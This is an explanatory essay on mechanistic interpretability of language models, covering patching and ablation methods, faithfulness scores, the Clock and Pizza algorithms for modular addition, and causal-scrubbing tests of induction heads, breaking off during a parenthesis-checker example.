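# Bags of heuristics and clean algorithms in language-model mechanisms

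## How explanations of a model's mechanism are written and scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the activity inside a trained neural network to work out what computation produces its output. Most of this work concerns language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Given the text "226 - 68 =", a language model may well continue with "158". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses this subtraction as its running example. The right answer reveals little about the mechanism, because at least three quite different mechanisms would produce it.

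The model might have stored the answer. The line "226 - 68 = 158" could have occurred in its training text, and training could have linked that exact input to that exact output. This is an inefficient way to handle many subtractions, because each needs its own link, and there are 500,500 subtractions of whole numbers below 1,000 with a non-negative answer.

A model might instead combine many partial rules. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, Nikankin and colleagues found one internal unit that becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Suppose we add two invented rules. A second unit responds to a 6 minus an 8 in the last place and favours answers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third favours answers from 140 to 165, so only 158 fits all three rules. Each rule adds some support to several numbers, and the model gives the number with the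 most support.

The model might instead run one procedure, such as the column subtraction that children learn. In the ones column, 6 minus 8 needs a borrowed ten, which gives 8. The tens column has 1 left, and subtracting 6 from it needs another borrowed ten, which gives 5. The hundreds column has 1 left, so the answer is 158. The same steps work for every other subtraction.

A *memorised association* is a stored link from one particular input to one particular output. A *heuristic* is a narrow rule that gives evidence about the answer on some inputs but does not settle it on all of them. A *bag of heuristics* is a mechanism in which many such rules each add a little support to candidate answers, and the total determines the output. An *algorithm* is a procedure with a short description that gives the right answer over the whole range of inputs. These categories overlap. A heuristic that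 applies to a single input is a memorised association, and an algorithm can use memorised associations, as when a child doing column subtraction recalls that sixteen minus eight is eight. The cases differ in how many inputs each rule covers and how short a complete description of the mechanism can be.

A model that has the column procedure and carries it out properly will also get 731 - 295 right. But a bag of heuristics can fail on scattered problems where its rules only weakly support the correct answer, and nobody can predict which problems those are without knowing the rules.

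### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work on *tokens*: words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Llama-3-8B has one token for each whole number up to 1,000, so "226 - 68 =" takes up four tokens. The model produces the answer as a single token, in one pass through the network, without writing out any steps. Most of the mechanisms that researchers have analyzed in detail are one-step computations like this in small or mid-sized models, which differ from the large models of 2026 that reason at length before answering.

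The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*.

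Layers contain two kinds of component. An *attention head* takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another, for instance carrying "68" to the position of the equals sign. The heads in a layer work in parallel and each adds its own output, so researchers can examine them one by one. An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on each position separately.

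After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit of "158" is also a sum of contributions from the components, apart from a rescaling step. This makes a bag of heuristics possible, because small contributions from unrelated components add up.

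An MLP splits further, into *neurons*. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,v_i,\qquad a_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here *x* is the vector entering the MLP and *n* is the number of neurons. Neuron *i* has a *key* $k_i$, and the product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches it. The function *f* turns that match into an activation $a_i$, which is typically close to zero when the match is poor. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, its *value* $v_i$, scaled by the activation. The unit for answers between 150 and 180 fits this description if its value raises the logits of the tokens from "150" to "180".

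Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this reading on a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key fired on texts ending in "substitutes", another on passages about television shows. But the patterns covered only 65% to 80% of the fragments, and the students saw only each key's strongest triggers, so their labels may not describe a key's weaker activations. The evidence about values was weaker, since even in the upper layers a value's top token matched the word that followed the key's strongest trigger in only up to 3.5% of cases. That was far above chance (0.0004%), but in the lower layers the rate was close to zero.

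A list of what individual neurons do does not yet explain what their layer does, because the sum of their outputs can favour a token that no neuron ranks first. In one study, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. On at least about 68% of inputs, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it.

Newer models have an extra multiplying gate in *f*, but the output is still a sum of activations times values. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared raw neurons in models such as Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activity into readable parts. The two scored in similar ranges. On a test of whether a model's features predict properties of a text, the neurons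 of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.876 and the autoencoder's features scored 0.879. A transformer with random, untrained weights scored 0.837 on the same test, so a high score is weak evidence that the units mean anything.

Researchers often use the *logit lens* to find out which tokens a vector favours. They take a vector from the middle of the model, such as a neuron's value vector, and multiply it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the model's final state. This produces a ranking of tokens, which is meaningful only if that layer encodes information in roughly the same way as the last one.

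### Patching and ablation

*PatchLens* (2026) explains *activation patching* for non-expert readers. Unlike the logit lens, which only reads a model's internal state, activation patching intervenes on it. In the arithmetic case, a researcher runs the model on "21 + 17 =" and saves the output of every component. The researcher then runs "226 - 68 =", but overwrites one component's output with its saved output from the first run. If the probability of "158" falls and that of "38" rises, the answer depends on that component. Repeating this for every component shows which ones the answer depends on.

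Activation patching finds only the components that handle what differs between two prompts, so the results depend on the choice of the second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence instead finds those that track the language, and may miss those that recall the fact.

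Patching one component at a time also limits what researchers can learn. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that a head whose patch moves a logit by 0.5 may not move it by the same amount once an earlier head has also changed. Single patches generally cannot detect such an interaction. They measured one between two attention heads in GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model) and found that changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat the result as exploratory, and it covers only one of the model's many connections.

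Patching leads to two kinds of claim. A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components that researchers hold responsible for a task. A *hypothesis* also states what each of them computes, for example that a given neuron detects answers between 150 and 180. To test either, researchers disturb everything that it treats as irrelevant and check whether the model still performs. Removing a component's information in this way is *ablation*, and it comes in three main forms:

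- Zero ablation sets the component's activity to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with its activity on another prompt, usually a random one, which makes it a form of activation patching.

Replacing a component's activity with zero, with its mean or with a resampled value tests different claims. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a method for testing hypotheses that relies on resampling. It argues that "this component doesn't matter" normally means that the component's activity carries no information relevant to the task. Resampling breaks the link between the activity and the current input but keeps the activity among the values it normally takes. Zero may be far from those values, and so may the mean. For example, a component that outputs 3 half the time and -3 the other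 half has a mean of 0, which the later layers never receive.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, add that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the prompts. If every prompt is a sum, a mean-ablated component can still signal that a number should come next. Zero ablation removes that signal too, so a circuit that must work with everything else zero-ablated also has to include the components that produce it. In their view, the ablation method therefore partly defines the task.

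### Faithfulness, loss recovered and the remainder

*Faithfulness* is the share of the full model's performance that survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. If *P* is some measure of performance, the usual formula is

$$F=\frac{P(\text{circuit})-P(\text{nothing})}{P(\text{model})-P(\text{nothing})}$$

where $P(\text{nothing})$ is the performance with every component ablated. Suppose *P* is the logit of "158" minus the logit of some wrong answer. The intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.65. Then *F* is 3.15 divided by 3.5, or 90%.

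*Loss recovered* applies the same idea to the model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, where lower is better:

$$R=\frac{L(\text{baseline})-L(\text{hypothesis})}{L(\text{baseline})-L(\text{model})}$$

For the baseline, Redwood Research shuffles the correct labels so that they no longer match the questions, which makes the baseline easy to beat. Suppose a model answers evenly balanced yes-or-no questions correctly with 99% confidence. Its loss is about 0.01, but rises to about 2.31 with shuffled labels because the model is then confidently wrong half the time. A coin flip has a loss of 0.69, so under the formula it recovers 70%.

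Either score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. In the faithfulness example, a circuit that scored 4.7 alone would reach 120%. This happens when some of the ablated components push the output away from the right answer, as inhibitory components do. A hypothesis can also score near 100% despite omissions, if the helpful and harmful parts it leaves out cancel. A circuit that scored -0.2 would get -20%, because it favours the wrong answer and does worse than the fully ablated model.

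Miller and colleagues re-examined a known circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to finish a sentence. The original evaluation found that the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components, which fits the claimed circuit better, the median score rose well above 100%, and scores on some prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts also gave substantially higher figures than taking the percentage of the averages.

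The choice of *P* also affects the score. Nikankin and colleagues divide the correct answer's logit by the largest logit of any token. If the correct token has a logit of 19 and another has 20, the model answers wrongly but still earns 0.95, so high faithfulness on this measure does not imply an equally high share of correct sums. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses the same ratio. Its circuit test ablates only neurons in the later layers, leaving all attention heads and the earlier layers intact, but its score of zero is set by ablating everything. The intact parts therefore account for some of the resulting score.

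The *remainder* is the part of a model's performance that a circuit or hypothesis fails to reproduce under such a test. A score of 90% leaves a remainder of 10%, but this percentage measures only the remainder's size. A circuit could score 90% by recovering nine tenths of the logit difference on every sum, or by recovering all of it on nine sums in ten and none on the tenth. Only the second pattern looks much like a missing rule for particular cases. When Redwood Research's hypotheses about a small model that checks brackets recovered 72% to 88%, the write-up attributed the gap to pathways the hypotheses had missed or features they had described imperfectly. One of its authors later commented on such percentages: "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

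If a hypothesis that describes a general procedure recovers 90% of a model's performance, the missing 10% could come from narrow rules that it left out, but there are other possible explanations. The hypothesis may also have omitted computation as general as the part it describes, such as a second route for the same information. Components outside the circuit may duplicate work done inside it; Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over the function of a head that researchers disable. The ablation itself may also lower performance by feeding the remaining components mixtures of activity that never occur when the model runs undisturbed.

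## Modular addition in small transformers: a clean algorithm and its unexplained part

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The task has few possible inputs and its mathematics is well understood, so it is easier to recognise an algorithm in a network trained to do it.

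In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on this task alone. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. Within about 1,400 passes over the training data (epochs), the network had learned the training pairs but still did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising *grokking*.

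### The Clock algorithm

The fully trained network adds by rotation. Its embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, places each number on a circle. The number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where $w=2\pi k/113$. The whole number *k*, called the *frequency*, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, an encoding called a *Fourier feature*.

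To add two numbers, the network must add their angles, but it has only their cosines and sines. The attention and MLP layers combine these according to two school identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Adding a full turn to an angle changes neither its cosine nor its sine, so the wrap-around needs no extra step. The output weights then score every candidate answer *c*:

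$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

For 50 + 80 with *k* = 14, the two angles are 70.1° and -31.9°, ignoring full turns. Their cosines are 0.34 and 0.85, and their sines are 0.94 and -0.53. The identities give 0.34 × 0.85 - 0.94 × (-0.53) = 0.79 for the cosine of the summed angle, and 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (-0.53) = 0.62 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is the angle for 17.

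So 17 scores 1, but 25 sits only 3.2° away and scores 0.998. This frequency hardly distinguishes the two. At *k* = 35, however, 25 lies almost opposite 17 and scores -0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies and added up their scores. If each counts equally, the totals for three candidates are:

| Frequency *k* | Score of 17 (right) | Score of 25 | Score of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
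| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | -0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | -0.418 | -0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 1 and 33, which tie on either side of 17. The trained network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, but the curves still peak together only at the right answer. Researchers now call this procedure the *Clock* algorithm.

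Several ablations support the account. The algorithm needs ten directions in the MLP's output, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers. They also replaced the network's logits with a weighted sum of the five cosine curves. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits, yet the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. At the end of training, then, the 5% of variation that the formula missed was slightly worsening the network's predictions. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

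### When the remainder was memorisation

Earlier in training, the Clock left a large part of the network's behaviour unexplained. Nanda and colleagues tracked this part with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when its logits include only the Clock's terms at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training pairs after those frequencies are removed from the logits. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so removing five should leave them mostly intact, while a network that relies on the Clock should fail.

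During the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell together with training loss while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was answering the training pairs without the Clock. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary loss curves were flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to depend on the Clock even for pairs it had already memorised. Loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the phase that the paper calls *cleanup*. By then the Clock was already in place, and the network was losing the memorised answers that had interfered with it.

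Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a standard training rule that keeps shrinking a network's weights. The Clock can add every pair using smaller weights than it takes to memorise just the training pairs. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes a related account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. That account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when trained further on much less data.

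At epoch 1,400, a hypothesis that described only the Clock would have accounted for almost none of the network's performance on the training pairs. The rest came from memorised associations. The excluded loss alone could not have shown this, because a general procedure that used other frequencies would also survive the deletion of these five. But such a procedure would have worked on unseen pairs too, and the network failed on those. Researchers can seldom run the same check on a large language model because they rarely know exactly which inputs it was trained on.

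The memorising and general parts may also be less separate than the two measures suggest. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed grokking in a simpler network without attention, with a modulus of 23. While the network memorised, many frequencies were already growing at different speeds inside each neuron, and together they overfitted the training pairs. Weight decay later pruned all but the strongest frequency in each neuron. On this account, the memorised answers and the general algorithm grew in the same neurons, so no list of components could have separated them.

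### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock multiplies cosines and sines together. Attention can help with this because a head multiplies the information it moves by attention weights, which also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention weights so that attention could only add the two numbers' vectors. The network still learned addition with a modulus of 59 perfectly, but it used a different procedure, which they named the *Pizza* algorithm.

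The numbers again lie on a circle. Instead of adding their angles, the network takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum share that line, and the region around it looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices. The MLP then doubles the angle, for which absolute values are enough, because |cos *t*| - |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. An MLP can build absolute values easily. The resulting score for candidate *c* is

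$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers lie on the circle. The factor is zero when they lie opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a single Pizza circle cannot distinguish the two pairs even though their sums are 8 and 10.

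Zhong and colleagues checked this by deleting everything from the embedding except one circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed at particular differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits of these cut-down networks, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its errors with one circle did not depend on the difference between the numbers.

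Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the ordinary attention the network kept, and found a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. Many networks seemed to use neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed circles, and in others the numbers lay along lines or looping curves. They concluded that even a simple task can have a surprising variety of solutions.

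### Numerical integration in the MLP

Both accounts describe the MLP's inputs and outputs. The researchers confirmed that the MLP turns one into the other by running it on every possible pair, which shows that it works but doesn't explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) looks inside the MLPs of fixed-attention networks.

They found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, an offset on the circle. Leaving aside the factor for the distance between *a* and *b*, the neuron's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi)]$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its effect on candidate *c* is close to proportional to $\cos(wc+2\phi)$, with almost exactly twice the offset. The MLP multiplies these two quantities for each neuron and adds up the results. Because the offsets are spread fairly evenly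 around the circle, the total approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the value of the curve at that neuron's offset and whose width comes from the size of its weights. The neurons double the angle only together, through the total area of their rectangles.

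In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the neurons' total differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. They also used the weights alone to compute a guaranteed upper limit on this error, which was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. That limit is low enough to show that the explanation captures something real about the weights, but it is far above the true error, and they say they do not fully understand how the rectangles' errors cancel. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched. In those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The researchers did not run this test on the other 51, so the integral may describe them less well.

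The new explanation had a gap of its own. These networks should have produced Pizza scores, but the Clock formula fitted their logits better (an R² of 0.98, against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weak second frequency in most neurons, twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which favours the right answer most strongly when *a* and *b* lie opposite each other, where the main term vanishes. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles with the same formula, but judged that they mattered little to the final predictions. Someone who knew only which sums benefit from this term might have taken it for a special rule about opposite pairs. In fact the same formula applies to every pair. Both times, a general operation filled the gap, with no sign of separate heuristics.

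### One algorithm built from weak evidence

Work since 2025 has narrowed the difference between the Clock and the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four designs. In networks with ordinary attention, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed a filled disc of midpoints, just as they did in networks with fixed attention. They would have formed a circle if the networks added angles before the MLP, as the Clock description says. The inputs also formed a disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. The paper concludes that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. This changes the account of what happens between input and output, but not of the angles at the input or the cosine scores at the output.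 The original evidence for multiplication in attention was already limited, since only two of the four heads in the 2023 network formed products, each at a single frequency.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, though each condition alone allows several evenly spaced numbers. The frequencies narrow down the answer in the same way, but only approximately. In the example above, frequency 14 supports 17 together with 1, 9, 25 and 33, while other frequencies support other sets that also contain 17. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus,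 which matched what the networks learned for moduli up to 4,999.

The template also accounts for most of what had looked irregular. According to McCracken and colleagues, the lines and looping curves appear when a plot combines two directions from different frequencies. About a quarter of their networks contained neurons that respond to several related frequencies at once. These neurons are also combinations of sine waves rather than narrow rules for awkward sums. In one network, deleting a whole group of them barely changed the accuracy.

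A single neuron in these networks nevertheless looks a lot like a heuristic. He and colleagues show that its output contains a term for the right answer plus other terms that depend on the neuron's offset and can favour wrong answers. They compare the sum over neurons to a majority vote in which most of these errors cancel. Even in an idealised network with perfectly balanced neurons, the errors don't fully cancel, and the numbers 2*a* and 2*b* each receive half as much extra support as the right answer. For 50 + 80 with a modulus of 113, those numbers are 100 and 47.

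Many small, unreliable contributions are not enough to identify a bag of heuristics, because modular addition has them too. It counts as an algorithm because one short formula, with a different frequency and offset for each neuron, describes nearly all of these contributions. Such a formula can be hard to see in the wrong coordinates. An earlier study of modular multiplication reported that networks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabels each number by its discrete logarithm, an exponent that turns multiplication into addition, and describes a version of the Clock for that task. A mechanism that looks like a set of unrelated rules may therefore have a better description that hasn't been found yet, though this isn't guaranteed.

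Researchers are still working out why training finds this structure. In the analysis by He and colleagues, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that comes to dominate is the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover Fourier features just because they can solve the task, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

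Each of these networks learned a single task, with thousands of epochs to settle on a compact solution and no other use for its neurons. The task is also unusually regular, since one rule covers every pair and leaves no exceptions to memorise. A language model learns addition from scattered examples alongside everything else in its training text. Researchers have found Clock-like addition in some pretrained models, but there is less reason to expect one formula to account for nearly every neuron involved. Restricted and excluded loss are also harder to apply to language models because they depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues could identify only after they had worked out the finished network by hand.

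## Induction heads in a two-layer model: what refining the hypothesis found

Ordinary text repeats itself. If a novel has already used the name "Dursley", a model that later reads "Mrs. Durs" can predict "ley" by finding the earlier "urs" and copying what came after it. Researchers call this *induction*. After [A][B]...[A], the model predicts [B], whatever tokens A and B are. But unlike the networks trained only on modular addition, a language model learns this general rule alongside everything else that helps it predict text.

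In 2022 Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction on a small language model and found that the account recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then refined it until it recovered about 90%. From these refinements, we can see most of what the standard account missed.

### How an induction head works

At each position *i*, an attention head computes a query $q_i$. It also has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every position *j* up to *i*. (These are separate from the keys and values of MLP neurons.) Leaving out a scaling factor and a final matrix, the head's output is

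$$\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much position *i* attends to position *j*, and it is large when the query at *i* matches the key at *j*. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head gets information from, and values determine what it copies.

The standard account comes from Elhage and colleagues and involves two heads in successive layers. Suppose the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley":

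1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each token to the one before it. At "ley", it adds the information that the previous token was "urs".
2. In the second layer, the *induction head* forms a query from the current token, which is the second "urs". This query matches the key at the earlier "ley", because that key contains the "urs" that the previous-token head put there.
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the current position, which raises the logit of "ley".

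One layer would not be enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that "ley" and the second "urs" share no information until the first layer has run.

### Testing the account with causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests all the parts of such an account at once. The researchers first rewrite the model so that every path from the text to the output has its own copy of the components it passes through. In the original model, an induction head's queries, keys and values all depend on the same first-layer output. In the rewritten model, each of the three has its own copy of the first layer, and each copy can run on a different text. If all the copies receive the same text, the output is identical to the original model's.

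The researchers then feed the real text to the paths that matter according to the hypothesis, and an unrelated text to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the unrelated text should not change the average loss.

The model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head and two induction heads. They measured the loss on web text, but only after tokens for which induction usually predicts better than simple statistics about which token follows which. They chose these tokens without checking whether induction was right in each case. The hypotheses would have scored lower if the researchers had measured the loss on all tokens.

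The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text instead of the real one, the loss rose to 0.213, and the probability the model typically gave the right token fell from about 85% to 81%. The rest of the model ran normally on the real text throughout. A hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 increase in loss that it reverses, so it measures how well the hypothesis accounts for the contribution of these two heads.

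### From 35% to 91%

In the standard account, the induction heads' queries come only from the current token, their values only from the token they copy, and their keys only from the previous-token head. Together these three claims recovered 35%, corresponding to a loss of 0.194. The researchers had asked some of the people who first studied induction heads to predict this score, and their guesses were roughly right.

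| Version of the hypothesis | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads undisturbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describes three of those heads by a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
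| Adds exceptions for particular tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

First-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes every token's vector in a regular way before the induction heads read it. In the standard account, the induction heads read the raw vector, so the first refinement added this change. In the refined version, the real tokens pass through all the first-layer heads, but the attention patterns come from the unrelated text. The induction heads therefore receive each first-layer head's typical effect, but no information about how it responded to this particular text. Adding this general effect raised the score to 62%.

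The next refinement gave the queries and keys access to the last three tokens, which raised the score to 76%. One likely reason is that longer matches are better evidence. If "D" and "urs" have occurred together before, "ley" is a safer prediction than if only "urs" has. That would be another general rule. The researchers also suggested that the heads might copy only after certain tokens, which would be closer to a collection of narrow rules. The test shows that the extra tokens matter, but not which of these ways the heads use them.

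The test itself caused part of the remaining shortfall in the score. Three first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them attended to every "Democratic" so far. All copies of a token have the same vector in the first layer, so it makes no difference which of them a head attends to. But the scrubbed model took these heads' attention patterns from another text, where the copies were in other places. The heads then mixed in the wrong tokens, which they seldom do when the model runs normally. When the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head undisturbed, the score rose to 91%, with a loss of 0.165.

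The 91% version explains less than its score suggests. Half of the first-layer heads now ran on the real text, so anything they did counted as recovered, whether or not anyone understood it. The researchers therefore tested a more specific claim, that the three copy-attending heads could be treated as attending only to the current token. The score for queries fell only from 98% to 97%, so this simple description captured nearly everything those heads contributed to the queries. The more specific version is a better explanation, even though the total score fell to 86%, mainly because the previous-token head's attention again came from another text.

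The write-up's introduction gives a third figure for the final hypothesis, 89%, which comes from an appendix about the previous-token head. This head sometimes attends to tokens other than the previous one. In "I've", for example, the apostrophe can take up two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips over them to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" or "an" and at the tokens "." and "to". The researchers listed such cases and swapped attention patterns between two positions only if both were on the list or both were off it. This raised the score for keys from 91% to 94% and the total from 86% to 89%.

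These exceptions are the only clearly narrow piece the researchers recovered, and they accounted for three points. The true figure may be higher, since the researchers said their list missed many cases and grouped together tokens that shift the head's attention in different ways. Even so, the version that left four of the eight first-layer heads completely undisturbed scored only two points more.

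### The last tenth

The researchers stopped at about 90%, and nobody analyzed the rest. They did notice that one of the copy-attending heads also attended from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party", which might be part of the remainder. They guessed that this was related to *soft induction*, in which seeing A followed by B makes tokens similar to B more likely after tokens similar to A. They also thought the head probably had other uses, such as predicting common word pairs directly.

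However, soft induction through this head cannot explain much of the missing tenth. The 91% version left the head undisturbed, so its score already included whatever the head contributed. The 86% version removed everything the head did beyond its simple description, but the score for queries fell by only one point. This result covers only tokens that the researchers chose because exact induction helps there, so soft induction may matter more elsewhere.

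The separate scores suggest a more ordinary source for the remaining 9%. In all six versions, the total is within 1.5 percentage points of the product of the scores for queries, keys and values. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, and the measured total was 35%. For the 91% version, 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97 is 0.92. We would expect this if an induction head needs all three inputs to be right at once. Three descriptions that are each off by 2% or 3% would then leave a remainder of 9% without any additional mechanism. But we can't tell from the scores what those small errors consist of.

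Christopher Olah, who helped write the paper that introduced induction heads, thought the experiment mostly refined the description of a single mechanism. He compared it to finding that a neuron labeled as a golden-retriever detector in fact responds to floppy ears on several breeds of dog, so the label is wrong but the neuron still does only one thing. He also said that he and his coauthors had always thought induction heads could match more than one token. But his evidence that these heads mainly do induction came from informally looking at many random examples, and he accepted that they might have other minor functions.

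One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing drew a more pessimistic conclusion, later writing that the results had shown induction heads were not the simple circuit that many people claimed. Redwood Research gave up its interpretability work a few months later, partly because of these experiments.

### A parenthesis checker

The same team tested an explanation of a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model was right on 99.99% of random strings, with a loss of 0.0003. According to the explanation, the model applies two tests. The *count test* checks that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The *depth test* checks that, reading from right to left, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. Two attention heads pass on the result of the count test, and a third passes on the result of the depth test.

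In a second kind of swap, the researchers replaced the output of a count-test head with its output on a random string that has the same result on the count test. If the head conveys only that result, the swap should change nothing.

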